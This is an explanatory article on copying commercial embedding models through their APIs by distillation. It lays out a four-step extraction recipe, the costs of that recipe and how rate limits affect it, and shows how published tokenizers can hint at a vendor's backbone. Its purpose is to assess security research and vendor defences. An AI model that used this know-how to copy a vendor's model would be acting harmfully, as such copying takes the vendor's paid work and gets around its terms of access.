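# Hiding the base model and tokenizer of a commercial embedding model as a defence against copying

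## What an embedding service sells and how it can be copied

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots that look things up in a company's documents rely on these vectors, which OpenAI, Google, Cohere and others sell over the internet. A buyer who collects enough of them can train a second network to produce nearly the same vectors, and then has little reason to keep paying. One proposed defence is for the vendor to keep secret which existing network it built the model from and how the model splits text into pieces.

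### Vectors and search

Suppose a model produces vectors of only three numbers. Someone types the query "why won't my car start?" into a search box, and the collection behind it holds two passages, one on flat batteries and one on baking bread. The model gives:

- query: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- battery passage: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- bread passage: (0, 0.6, 0.8)

The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

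$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

All three vectors have length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1 and the score is just the top. The query scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 with the battery passage and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with the bread passage, so the battery passage ranks first, even if it shares no words with the query. Real services work the same way with longer vectors. In its developer guide *Vector embeddings*, OpenAI recommends cosine similarity and notes that its vectors also have length 1.

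A customer reaches the model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The request holds a text and the name of a model, and the reply holds the vector. OpenAI's *Create embeddings* gives an example in which the text is "Hello world" and the vector is cut down to three numbers, (0.267, 0.535, 0.802). By default, OpenAI's larger model returns 3,072 numbers. Other vendors add a few settings. According to Voyage AI's *Text embedding models*, a customer may send up to 1,000 texts at once and mark them as queries or documents. Voyage then puts a short instruction, whose wording it publishes, in front of each marked text. The customer stores the document vectors in an index, so each new search needs only one more vector, that of the query.

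Vendors charge by the token. A tokenizer, a program with a fixed vocabulary, splits text into pieces called tokens before the network processes it. Common words are single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. Voyage AI's *Tokenization* gives the example of "uncharacteristically", which becomes four tokens. OpenAI charges 13 cents per million tokens for its larger model, which works out to about 9,600 pages of text per dollar.

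### How a vendor builds the model

Almost every vendor builds its embedding model by adapting a backbone, a network already trained on large amounts of general text. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for Google's current embedding model, whose backbone is Gemini, the company's general-purpose language model.

The tokenizer first cuts the input into tokens. The backbone turns each token into a vector that also reflects the tokens on either side. A text of 50 tokens produces 50 vectors, which pooling combines into one; Google takes their average. A last layer, whose weights were random before training, maps the average to the 3,072 numbers that the customer receives.

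At this point the vectors are not yet much good for search, because the backbone learned to predict text and not to place questions near their answers. Contrastive fine-tuning changes that. Each training example has a query *q*, a matching text *p*⁺ and sometimes a "hard negative" *p*⁻, a text that looks relevant and is not. The training adjusts the network to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

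$$L_i=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q_i,p_i^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q_i,p_i^+)/\tau}+e^{\mathrm{sim}(q_i,p_i^-)/\tau}+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{\mathrm{sim}(q_i,p_j^+)/\tau}}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the matching texts of the other queries in the same batch (leaving out duplicates), and τ is a small number that sharpens differences in similarity. The loss is low when the query is much closer to its own match than to everything else. In the car example, with the bread passage as the only wrong answer and τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.002. If the two similarities were swapped, it would be 6.

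Google does this in two stages, first with a very large set of noisy pairs and then with a wider range of tasks, many with hard negatives. It then averages the weights (the network's learned numbers) from several training runs. Much of the vendor's labour goes into preparing the pairs. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) reports 51 million curated pairs from 122 datasets for a family of open models built on Qwen3.5, a backbone from the Chinese company Alibaba.

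### The market in late 2026

Four vendors stand out for text search. The database company MongoDB owns Voyage AI and lists its voyage-4 models in *Text Embeddings*. Cohere launched two new models on 30 September 2026 and describes them in *Embed 5*. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 has been generally available since 22 April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2*. OpenAI announced its models much earlier, in January 2024, in *New embedding models and API updates*, and still markets the larger one as its most capable embedding model.

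*Embedding Models*, Sarı's benchmark for the analyst firm AIMultiple, tested 25 models on 200 questions from finance, law, technical support and medicine. It scored the first ten search results using nDCG@10, which is highest when the most relevant results come first.

| Vendor | Models | nDCG@10 (Sarı) | Backbone that the vendor names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage AI | voyage-4-large, voyage-4, voyage-4-lite | 0.851, 0.829, 0.793 | none for these; Qwen credited for the small open model |
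| Cohere | Embed 5 Pro, Embed 5 Fast | 0.850, 0.839 | none |
| Google | Gemini Embedding 2 | 0.830 | Gemini |
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-large, text-embedding-3-small | 0.704, 0.657 | none |

The order at the top means little because Sarı found no significant difference between voyage-4-large and either Cohere model, Gemini Embedding 2 or voyage-4. The questions were also unusual, because Sarı kept only those on which keyword search had failed. The same benchmark includes embedding models from Mistral and Perplexity. Xie lists Amazon and ByteDance among the firms that offer leading multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, only through an API. Alibaba, Tencent and NVIDIA let anyone download theirs.

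Google is the most open of the four about the backbone, and had already named Gemini as the starting point of its previous model in *Gemini Embedding* (2025). But Google does not release Gemini's weights, so a thief who knows the name still has no model to start from. On the download page for its free small model, *voyage-4-nano*, Voyage AI thanks Alibaba's Qwen team for foundational work, and the sample code there has "Qwen3" in the name of the model class. MongoDB reveals less about the hosted Voyage models. *MoE & Shared Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes voyage-4-large as a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only a few of its many parts, and the rest of the family as ordinary dense networks, but does not name their backbones. OpenAI's guide names a tokenizer but no backbone. Cohere's changelog lists vector sizes, input lengths and languages for Embed 5, but no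 backbone.

### Copying by distillation

A thief can copy a model through its API by distillation, which means training another model to reproduce its outputs. This does not require the finished weights, which stay on the vendor's servers. The model being copied is the target model, and the copy is the thief model. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) of the University of Waterloo used this method on one model from OpenAI and one from Cohere. The method has four steps.

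1. Collect texts. Any large and varied collection will do, such as web passages and search queries. The thief does not need to know which passage answers which query.
2. Buy the vectors. The thief sends the texts to the API and stores each reply next to its text. The number of texts is the query budget.
3. Train the thief model. The thief picks a backbone, runs the same texts through it and adjusts its weights until its vectors match the ones from the API.
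4. Use the copy, which now runs on the thief's own machines at no charge per token.

Step 2 is cheap. Sarı paid $3.91 to embed 341,040 short passages with OpenAI's larger model, $3.40 with Embed 5 Pro and $6.68 with Gemini Embedding 2, or roughly ten to twenty dollars per million passages. Voyage accepts up to 1,000 texts per request, so a million short passages can be embedded in a thousand requests. Some thieves may not have to buy embeddings at all, since OpenAI tells customers they own their vectors and may share them online.

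For step 3, Tamber and colleagues used a loss with no contrastive machinery in it:

$$L=-\frac{\cos(t_1,s_1)+\cos(t_2,s_2)+\dots+\cos(t_n,s_n)}{n}$$

where *tᵢ* is the target's vector for text *i* and *sᵢ* the thief's. This is just the average cosine similarity with a minus sign, and it reaches its minimum of −1 when every pair of vectors points the same way. If the two models produce vectors of different lengths, an extra layer at the end of the thief model makes up the difference. The thief therefore skips the vendor's most laborious step, because each vector already carries the result of training on millions of curated pairs.

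Distillation is also an ordinary engineering tool. In *LEAF*, Vujanic and Rückstieß (2025) of MongoDB's research group use it to make small models that can stand in for a large one. They point out that the method needs no relevance judgements and works on models whose internals are inaccessible.

### Fidelity and standalone quality

A copy can be judged by its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs agree with the target's. It can also be judged by its standalone quality, which is how well it does the job without using anything from the target.

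In the car example, a thief model can match the target's standalone quality and still have terrible fidelity. If it produces the target's vectors with the first and third numbers swapped, the query becomes (0, 0.6, 0.8), the battery passage (0, 0.8, 0.6) and the bread passage (0.8, 0.6, 0). The query's similarities to the two passages are still 0.96 and 0.36, so the thief's search engine works exactly as well as the target's. But on an index that the target built, the thief's query vector scores 0.48 with the battery passage and 1.0 with the bread passage, so the motorist gets the bread passage first. The reverse cannot happen, because a thief model that reproduced every vector exactly would search exactly as well as the target.

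A competitor who wants to sell a rival service needs a model that produces good embeddings, but they don't have to match the target's. Its customers will build new indexes anyway, and the competitor loses nothing if the copy differs from the target by being better.

A copy's fidelity matters to a customer who already has an index of the target's vectors. As MongoDB explains, each model normally has its own coordinate system, so a company that has indexed billions of documents with one model must use that model for every later query or embed everything again. Documents need embedding only once, but queries keep arriving and usually cost more over time. A faithful copy would let the customer embed queries on its own hardware, with lower delay and without sending users' questions to a third party. Fidelity also matters to search manipulators, whom Tamber and colleagues mention. They tune a passage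 on the copy until it ranks high, expecting it to rank high on the original too.

Vendors have responded to the demand for cheaper search by offering compatible models. All voyage-4 models share one coordinate system, as do Embed 5 Pro and Fast, so a customer can index with the expensive model and search with a cheaper one. Voyage customers can also download a compatible query model, voyage-4-nano, for free. This removes one motive for customers to copy the model but doesn't affect a competitor's motive.

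### What a vendor can keep secret

The architecture is the network's type, how many layers it has and how wide they are. BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, comes in a base version with 110 million weights and a large version with 340 million. A thief who does not know the target's architecture has to guess which one to use.

The starting weights are the numbers in the backbone when the vendor began to fine-tune it. They are a separate secret from the architecture, because one architecture can have many different sets of weights. For example, a vendor could train BERT's published architecture from scratch on its own text. A thief who guessed "BERT" and downloaded Google's version would then have the right architecture but the wrong weights. The thief has a matched backbone only if both the architecture and the starting weights are the same as the vendor's.

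The tokenizer usually comes with the backbone. A language model holds one learned vector for each entry in its tokenizer's word list, so a vendor who changes the list has to relearn that part of the network. A known tokenizer is therefore a clue to the architecture and the starting weights. Vendors also have more reason to publish the tokenizer than other details of the model, because customers who pay by the token want to count tokens.

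Tamber and colleagues advise vendors to start from a backbone that an attacker would find "difficult or impossible" to guess, and not to expose details such as the tokenizer unnecessarily. This advice helps only if vendors can keep the backbone and tokenizer secret, and if an attacker who never learns them makes a worse copy as a result.

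## The copying of Cohere's and OpenAI's embedding models

Tamber and colleagues based their advice to vendors on a single comparison. They copied one model from Cohere and one from OpenAI, and found Cohere's easier to copy. Cohere's was also the one whose backbone they thought they could guess. They posted the first version of the paper in June 2024 and published a revised version, with a larger thief model, in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a language technology conference. The evidence for a backbone effect looks weaker with the larger thief.

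Other researchers had copied text encoders, but they knew the target's architecture and trained their copies on data from the same sources. The Waterloo group had only the access that any paying customer has.

### The two targets

The targets were the best embedding models that the two companies sold at the time.

| | Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per vector | 1,024 | 3,072 |
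| Longest input | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Separate settings for queries and documents | yes | no |
| Price per million tokens | $0.10 | $0.13 |
| Search score reported by the vendor (nDCG@10) | 0.550 | 0.554 |
| Suspected backbone | a variant of BERT large | unknown, probably not BERT |

The search scores come from MTEB, a public benchmark for embedding models, and are nearly equal.

Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model is based on BERT because Cohere publishes its tokenizer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where the files list its type as BertTokenizer. They guess BERT large in particular because it produces vectors of 1,024 numbers, as Cohere's model does. The 512-token limit also fits, since the original BERT can't process anything longer. But they had no confirmation from Cohere, and many other networks also use BERT's tokenizer and produce vectors of 1,024 numbers.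 In the first version of the paper they mostly write "we suspect", but in one place they treat the BERT backbone as a fact.

The researchers had much less evidence about OpenAI's base model. OpenAI's embedding model reads far longer texts than BERT and returns longer vectors, so they thought it more likely that OpenAI had started from a large language model or from the encoder half of Google's T5. They did not rule out BERT entirely, because others have extended it to accept longer inputs.

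### Training the thief models

The training texts came from MS MARCO, a public collection of web passages and search queries. It has 8.8 million passages, some of which are just the beginning or end of another. Tamber and colleagues dropped these, leaving 8.4 million, and added 809,000 queries. They set aside half a million texts to check progress and trained on the other 8.7 million. They estimated that the vectors for all the texts would cost $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. Both estimates correspond to about 680 million tokens, or 74 per text.

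The thief models started from BERT base and, in the published version, also from BERT large. In the first version, the thief models trained on the full training set started from Contriever, which is BERT base with some extra training for search. All three are freely available.

A thief model reads a text and averages the vectors that its last layer produces for the tokens. With BERT base the average, *h*, has 768 numbers, too few to compare with a target vector of 1,024 or 3,072. A learnable linear layer makes up the difference:

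$$s = W h$$

For OpenAI's model, each of the 3,072 output numbers is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in *h*, so *W* is a table of 3,072 by 768 weights, about 2.4 million in all. These weights start out untrained, and the thief learns them along with the rest of the network.

Training then minimises the cosine loss, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the thief's vectors and the target's. For vectors of length 1 this is also a measure of distance. If *t* is the target's vector for a text and *s* is the thief's, then

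$$\|t-s\|^2 = 2\,(1-\cos(t,s))$$

so a thief that minimises the cosine loss is pulling its vectors towards the target's in the ordinary geometric sense.

A thief who only wants a working search engine can discard the linear layer afterwards and search with the 768 numbers in *h*. In the first version, the Cohere copy scored 0.530 on seven test sets with these shorter vectors and 0.533 with the full ones. Someone who wants to search an index of the target's own vectors must keep the layer, because the query vectors must be the same length as the indexed ones.

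Training on the full collection took 98 hours on one A100 graphics card, which rented for $1.30 an hour, or just under $128 in all. Including the cost of OpenAI's vectors, the total was at most $216. For the published version, Tamber and colleagues put the total at under $300.

### How well the copies search

Tamber and colleagues tested the copies on TREC-DL and BEIR. TREC-DL has questions about the MS MARCO passages, so the copies were searching passages they had already been trained on. BEIR is a set of search tasks from other fields, such as medicine, finance and fact-checking, which the copies had not been trained on.

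If the thief encodes both queries and passages, the score measures its standalone quality. If it encodes only the queries and searches passages that the target encoded, the score also depends on fidelity, because the thief's query vectors must be positioned correctly relative to the target's passage vectors. The published version adds a case in which the thief encodes only the passages.

In the first version, the Cohere model scored 0.528 on BEIR, while its copy scored 0.453 when it encoded everything and 0.516 when it encoded only queries. OpenAI's model scored 0.525, and its copy scored 0.433 and 0.453 respectively. On the 2019 TREC-DL questions, the Cohere copy scored 0.713 against its target's 0.696, though a lead that small on one small set of questions means little.

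The results on TREC-COVID, a collection of research papers about the pandemic, show that a copy's fidelity to its target and its standalone quality can differ widely. OpenAI's model scored 0.769. Its copy scored 0.611 alone but only 0.496 when it searched OpenAI's passage vectors. The Cohere copy scored 0.693 alone and 0.809 on Cohere's index, close to the 0.818 of Cohere's model.

### The case for a backbone advantage

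The best evidence that Cohere's model was easier to copy comes from runs with little training data. A thief model built on BERT base scored 0.675 on TREC-DL after training on 100,000 Cohere vectors. Trained on OpenAI's vectors, it scored only 0.649 with 400,000 texts and 0.686 with all 8.7 million. The two targets score about 0.71 and 0.72, so the Cohere copy came almost as close to its target as the OpenAI copy did with 87 times as much data.

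Tamber and colleagues think the reason is "perhaps" that Cohere's model and their thief model both derive from BERT. That is plausible, since a thief model that starts from the same base model as the vendor's would only have to learn what the vendor's fine-tuning changed.

But BERT base has half as many layers as BERT large and is narrower, and Google trained its weights separately. If Cohere did start from BERT large, the thief model in these runs had neither the target's architecture nor its starting weights. The two BERT models do share a tokenizer, a design family and the text Google trained them on. So even if the explanation is right, the runs show the benefit of a related backbone, not a matched one.

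The advantage is also worth little money. At the prices above, 100,000 Cohere vectors cost about 75 cents and 8.7 million OpenAI vectors about $83. In the first version, training took 8 hours with 100,000 texts and 98 hours with all 8.7 million, on different graphics cards. If either card costs $1.30 an hour, the first copy cost about $11 in total and the second about $210. So if the backbone explained the entire difference, hiding it would have added roughly $200 to this thief's costs.

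### The larger thief

BERT large is a better test because Cohere is believed to have used it as the backbone. If Cohere started from the same weights, a thief using BERT large shares its backbone with Cohere's model but not with OpenAI's. Its copy of Cohere's model should then keep more of the original's quality than its copy of OpenAI's.

The table gives each copy's BEIR score as a percentage of the target's. For the first version, for example, this is 0.453 / 0.528, or 85.8%.

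| The thief encodes | Cohere, Contriever thief (first version) | OpenAI, Contriever thief (first version) | Cohere, BERT large thief | OpenAI, BERT large thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queries and passages | 85.8% | 82.5% | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| queries only | 97.7% | 86.3% | 98.3% | 90.3% |
| passages only | – | – | 89.6% | 94.7% |

When the BERT large thief encodes both sides, the advantage disappears, because 89.2% and 89.0% are practically the same. This is the result that matters to a competitor who wants to sell a rival service, and by this measure Cohere was no worse off with its supposedly guessable backbone than OpenAI was with its hidden one.

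The larger thief model also helped the OpenAI copy more than the Cohere copy. From the first version to the published one, with both sides encoded, the OpenAI copy gained 6.5 percentage points and the Cohere copy gained 3.4. If a match with BERT large helped much, the Cohere copy should have gained more. The two versions also differ in other details, so this is only weak evidence.

In the one-sided results, the Cohere copy is clearly better at imitating queries, while the OpenAI copy is better at imitating passages. Averaged over the two cases, the shares are about 94% for Cohere and 92.5% for OpenAI. A vendor runs queries and passages through the same backbone, so it is hard to see why a shared backbone would help with queries and not with passages. Something that differs between queries and passages, such as Cohere's separate settings for them, seems a more plausible explanation.

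The strongest remaining evidence for the backbone explanation is the queries-only result, 98.3% for the Cohere copy against 90.3% for the OpenAI copy. This result matters to customers who already have an index of Cohere vectors and want to stop paying for queries, because the Cohere copy, unlike the OpenAI copy, is close to a drop-in replacement.

### Other differences between the targets

With only two targets, every difference between the two companies' models is a possible explanation. Several of them could be large.

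The number of dimensions in the vectors limits how closely a thief can copy them. The thief's outputs can vary in only as many independent directions as *h* has numbers, whatever the weights in *W*. A BERT large thief has 1,024, enough to cover every direction available to Cohere's model but only a third of those available to OpenAI's. If those 1,024 directions carry 90% of the squared length of an OpenAI vector, the thief's cosine similarity with it can't exceed √0.9, or about 0.95, even with perfect training.

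*Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025), a report on small search models, describes the same problem with a similar distance-based loss. Target vectors with more dimensions gave worse results, probably because the gap between them and the small model's own vectors was too wide, though the authors did not test this explanation.

Tamber and colleagues also joined the Cohere and OpenAI vectors end to end and trained a copy on the combined 4,096 numbers. In the first version, this copy scored 0.540 on seven test sets, slightly above the 0.530 of the copy trained on Cohere alone. Longer target vectors therefore don't necessarily hurt standalone quality, although they may still hurt fidelity. A fairer comparison of the two companies' models would have been easy. OpenAI trained its model so that customers can shorten the vectors with little loss, so a thief could have requested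 1,024 numbers from both companies.

Neither company disclosed its training data. If one of them fine-tuned on short web passages like those in MS MARCO, MS MARCO would be a better source of queries for copying that model. The targeted Cohere model is for English only, while OpenAI describes *text-embedding-3-large* as a model for English and other languages. OpenAI's model may also be much bigger than BERT large, and a small model can have trouble imitating a bigger one, whatever weights either started from.

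Cohere's separate settings for queries and documents probably made its model harder to copy, if they had any effect. Tamber and colleagues assumed that Cohere puts a different instruction in front of each kind of text, but they could not see the wording, so they put "Query: " or "Document: " in front of the thief model's texts instead. People who distil open models try to avoid such a mismatch. *DistilVDR* (2026), a system that searches images of document pages, gives its small query model the same instruction that the target was trained with. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, calls it critical that both models see the same input format.

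Finally, there was no thief from outside the BERT family. To isolate the effect of the backbone, one would need at least two thieves for each target, say one built on BERT and one on Llama, Meta's downloadable language model. With *S* for the share of the target's score that a copy keeps, the quantity of interest is:

$$\big[S(\text{Cohere, BERT})-S(\text{Cohere, Llama})\big]-\big[S(\text{OpenAI, BERT})-S(\text{OpenAI, Llama})\big]$$

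The first bracket is the benefit of using BERT to copy Cohere's model. The second removes the part of that benefit that comes from how well BERT copies models in general. Tamber and colleagues measured only the two BERT terms. They acknowledge the gap, and expect that large language models might copy these targets better, especially if the targets also started from such models.

### What a larger query budget costs

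A thief who can't match the base model may be able to compensate by buying more vectors. In the first version, the copy of OpenAI's model that encoded only queries kept 78% of the target's score on seven test sets after training on 100,000 texts, 80% after 200,000, 82% after 400,000 and 88% after 8.7 million. The last run started from Contriever and the others from BERT base. The gain from each doubling was shrinking, but the score was still rising.

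The obvious next step is to use new texts instead of repeating the same ones. The full run went through its 8.7 million texts up to 50 times, for a total of up to 435 million training examples. In about the same computing time, the thief could train once on each of 435 million different texts.

According to OpenAI's *Pricing*, the price of the larger model hasn't changed since the experiment. Batch mode, which returns results later, costs half as much, as an OpenAI employee confirmed on the company's forum in *Pricing discrepancy for embedding models between Pricing page and Model docs*. The estimates below assume 74 tokens per text, as in MS MARCO, and use Cohere's 2024 price.

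| Different texts | OpenAI, standard | OpenAI, batch | Cohere embed-english-v3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million (the whole collection) | $88 | $44 | $68 |
| 100 million | $960 | $480 | $740 |
| 435 million | $4,200 | $2,100 | $3,200 |
| 1 billion | $9,600 | $4,800 | $7,400 |

If the OpenAI copy kept improving at the average pace it showed between 400,000 and 8.7 million texts, training it on 435 million texts would raise its share from 88% to about 94%. That guess is optimistic because the gains were shrinking. Still, a few thousand dollars is very little for a company that wants to sell embeddings.

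MS MARCO passages are only a few lines each, and Tamber and colleagues warn that their copies may do badly on much longer texts. To fix that, a thief could add longer documents to the training data, but these cost more to embed. Ten million documents of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1,300 at OpenAI's standard price.

*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) notes that the Waterloo experiment assumed unrestricted access to the API. Vendors do limit their customers, but the limits are generous. OpenAI allows customers in its highest usage tier 10 million tokens a minute. At that rate, a thief who packs enough texts into each request can embed the MS MARCO collection in a little over an hour and a billion passages in about five days. A customer two tiers down, limited to 1 million tokens a minute, would need about 11 hours for the collection.

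### Attempts since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on the current models from Cohere, Google or Voyage AI. OpenAI still sells the model tested, at the same price, so the experiment could be repeated on it. The Cohere model tested is now two generations old, although Cohere still recommended it in *Deprecations* in April 2026 as one of the replacements for an older model. Cohere's newer Embed 5 Pro looks less like BERT. Cohere lists inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and default vectors of 2,048 numbers for it, neither of which matches the original BERT.

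An independent attempt to copy text-embedding-3-small, the cheaper of OpenAI's two models, did poorly. *Distilled Embedding Model (1536-d)*, by a Hugging Face user called Kabumbus, describes training a small model on 3.5 million texts to imitate it. The method was nearly the same as the Waterloo group's, with a cosine loss and a new linear layer that produces 1,536 numbers. The copy's vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.50 to 0.54 with OpenAI's. Kabumbus calls this "not a tight alignment" and recommends using the copy to embed both queries and documents.

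The mismatched backbone may not explain the result. Kabumbus froze most of the network and trained only the linear layer, the two blocks before it and possibly a final normalisation step, in a run that took five hours. Tamber and colleagues trained the entire network for 98 hours. An attacker who can change only the last layers depends much more on what the backbone already does, so this result is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could achieve.

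Two other papers add evidence that the recipe works on open models with unrelated backbones. Vujanic and Rückstieß also average the token vectors, whether or not the target does, and then apply a linear layer. Their loss measures the distance between the copy's vector and the target's instead of the angle. *DistilVDR* uses the cosine loss to fit a query model built on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, to target vectors of 4,096 numbers.

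*MoganBert-TR* tests a copy that differs more from its target. It trains a BERT-type network from scratch on Turkish text and then fits it to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model based on Alibaba's Qwen language model. The fitting uses a cosine loss, a linear layer from 768 to 3,072 dimensions and a small extra term that keeps the vectors spread out. Average nDCG@10 on ten search collections rose from 0.236 to 0.593. The starting network had no training for search, so a large rise is unsurprising. The result still shows that a thief can learn a lot from a target with a different architecture, starting weights and tokenizer. It doesn't show how much more a thief with a Qwen backbone would have learned.

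A mismatched tokenizer can be an obstacle to distillation, but mostly for methods that an API customer can't use. Strong embedding models often split text differently from the small models trained to imitate them, which makes aligning the two token by token computationally demanding or impossible. *TALAS* (2026), a method for distilling embedding models, avoids this problem by training only on stored vectors for whole texts. A thief has to do the same, because the API returns one vector per text and none for individual tokens.

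### The advice to vendors

Tamber and colleagues explain that an attacker who could not guess the base model would be unable to start a thief model "with the same architecture and weights". They add that using a unique or customised base model could make copying harder. They cite Cohere's published tokenizer as an example of a detail that a company should not expose unnecessarily.

They write only that a correct guess of the backbone "may" make copying easier, and they leave the testing of defences to later work. Their experiments did not include a vendor hiding or changing its backbone in response to an attack, or a thief switching to a better guess.

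Their warning about free vectors is better supported. Cohere had put vectors from embed-english-v3.0 on Hugging Face for all the MS MARCO passages, most of the training queries and many other collections, including some from BEIR. Researchers could use these without paying to embed millions of texts, but so could a thief, and the download covers nearly everything that the Waterloo group trained on. Using it cuts the $68 bill to almost nothing. The thief also hardly needs to contact the API, so rate limits don't apply and Cohere has few suspicious requests to notice.

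Tamber and colleagues told Cohere and OpenAI about their results more than a month before posting the paper. They did not release the copies or the training code, but offered researchers access on request.

Cohere can take down the vectors it published, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Vectors from a vendor's model may also be online even if the vendor never published any. The public part of Kabumbus's training data was 100,000 vectors of DBpedia entries from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Qdrant, which makes software for storing and searching vectors, had shared them on Hugging Face, as OpenAI's terms allow customers to do.

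## What the tokenizers of Cohere, Voyage and OpenAI reveal

Tamber and colleagues guessed the backbone of Cohere's model largely from a tokenizer that Cohere had published. Voyage AI and OpenAI publish their tokenizers too. A published tokenizer can identify its tokenizer family almost beyond doubt, because companies that build tokenizers separately don't end up with the same word list. It is much weaker evidence about the network's weights, and a thief can train a copy of the model without seeing the tokenizer.

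### How tokenizers differ

Many word lists come from byte pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single characters. It finds the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text, joins them into a new piece, and repeats this until the list is long enough.

Suppose the sample contains "the" five times, "then" three times and "hen" once. The pair "he" appears 9 times, "th" 8 times and "en" 4 times, so "he" becomes the first new piece on the list. The letter t then comes before "he" 8 times, so "the" becomes the second. If the sample also contained "this" twice, "th" would appear 10 times and become the first new piece instead. Real samples hold billions of words and real lists have tens of thousands of entries, so lists from different samples differ in thousands of places.

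The order of the entries also depends on the sample, because BPE adds the most common pairs first. The tokenizer joins pairs in the same order when it splits new text, so OpenAI's files store a rank next to each entry. Docs.rs' *splintr 0.9.1*, the manual of a third-party tokenizer library, describes this format line by line.

Three types of tokenizer are common, and each leaves its own mark on the pieces:

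| Type | Mark | Meaning of the mark | Some public models that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | ## | this piece continues a word | BERT |
| SentencePiece | ▁ | a space comes before this piece | Llama 2, T5, Gemma |
| Byte-level BPE | Ġ | a space comes before this piece | GPT-2, Llama 3, Qwen |

WordPiece first splits a text at spaces and punctuation. Within each word, it takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, then repeats this on what remains. BERT cuts "embeddings" into "em", "##bed", "##ding" and "##s". WordPiece needs no merge rules, so its tokenizer file has none.

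SentencePiece, a program from Google, treats a space as an ordinary character and writes it as "▁". It can build its list of tokens with BPE or another method. Byte-level BPE works on bytes, the units in which computers store text, so it can represent any character in any script. In its files, a space appears as "Ġ".

Voyage AI's documentation contains two of these marks on one page. One example shows "uncharacteristically" split into "▁un", "character", "ist" and "ically", which is the SentencePiece style. Another, for the model voyage-3.5, shows a sentence about food split into tokens starting with "The", "ĠMediterranean" and "Ġdiet", which is the byte-level style. One tokenizer would not normally produce both. Voyage probably wrote the first example for its early models, which used Llama 2's tokenizer, and left it in place when it changed tokenizers.

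The marks only narrow the list of candidates, but the rest of the file is more distinctive. According to Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, the manual of another third-party library, each OpenAI tokenizer consists of the ranked entries, a set of special tokens with fixed numbers, and a pattern that cuts text into rough chunks before BPE starts. Special tokens do technical jobs, such as marking the end of a text. The patterns differ slightly between companies. The one for OpenAI's newer list, which Docs.rs' *bpe-openai 0.3.0* reproduces, keeps up to three digits together, while Qwen's tokenizer cuts every number into single digits. Files on Hugging Face usually also include the tokenizer's class, which in Cohere's case was BertTokenizer.

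### Comparing a word list with public ones

Someone with a vendor's tokenizer file can compare it with the public ones in a few minutes. The public tokenizers are easy to get; Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.0* describes a single library that includes eleven tokenizers from OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral.

The first check is the length of the list. BERT's has 30,522 entries, Llama 2's 32,000, Qwen3's about 151,600, and OpenAI's two recent ones roughly 100,000 and 200,000. After that comes the content. The marks have to go first, since "▁diet" and "Ġdiet" are the same piece in different notation. For two lists *A* and *B*, the overlap is the number of entries in both divided by the number in either:

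$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The positions are an even better test. Among the entries that both lists contain, one can count the share with the same number:

$$P=\frac{\#\{w\in A\cap B:\ \mathrm{id}_A(w)=\mathrm{id}_B(w)\}}{|A\cap B|}$$

If a vendor took a public list of 100,000 entries and added 300 at the end, *J* would be 100,000 / 100,300, or 0.997, and *P* would be 1. Two lists built separately for English would still share thousands of common words, so *J* would be well above zero, but *P* would be close to zero because shared words would have the same position in both lists only by chance.

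Some cases fall in between because companies copy each other's lists. Meta built Llama 3's list of 128,000 entries by adding 28,000 new ones to 100,000 of OpenAI's, which gives a *J* of about 0.78. Alibaba's Qwen team also started from an OpenAI list. Neither company had OpenAI's weights, and both trained their models from scratch. A high overlap is therefore good evidence that one list is based on another, but it is no evidence that one model's weights are based on the other's.

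### Cohere

Cohere says its Hugging Face repository for embed-english-v3.0 contains the model's tokenizer. Besides the class name, the size of the word list suggests that this is BERT's tokenizer. The list is 232 kB, the same size as the one in Google's *bert-base-uncased*, the version of BERT that ignores capital letters. Lists of the same size could have different contents, but a list that Cohere had built itself would be very unlikely to have the same size to the nearest kilobyte.

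Cohere's and Google's versions of a second file, which holds the whole tokenizer, probably have the same content in different layouts. Cohere's is 712 kB and Google's 466 kB. The difference of 246 kB is about eight characters for each of BERT's 30,522 entries. Putting each entry on its own line adds exactly eight characters per entry, made up of the line break, the indentation and an extra space.

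Cohere put little else in the repository. Its configuration file is only 47 bytes long, which is too short to describe the network. The configuration file in Google's repository is 570 bytes long and gives details such as the number of layers.

The tokenizer reveals little about a model's size. The tokenizer file for embed-english-light-v3.0, Cohere's smaller English model of the same generation, is also 712 kB, but this model returns 384 numbers per text and the larger one returns 1,024. If each model's vector size is the width of its network, the two models started from different weights. Google never published a BERT with a width of 384, but Microsoft published MiniLM, a small relative of that width that uses BERT's word list. A thief who saw only the tokenizer could not tell which of these candidates was the base model.

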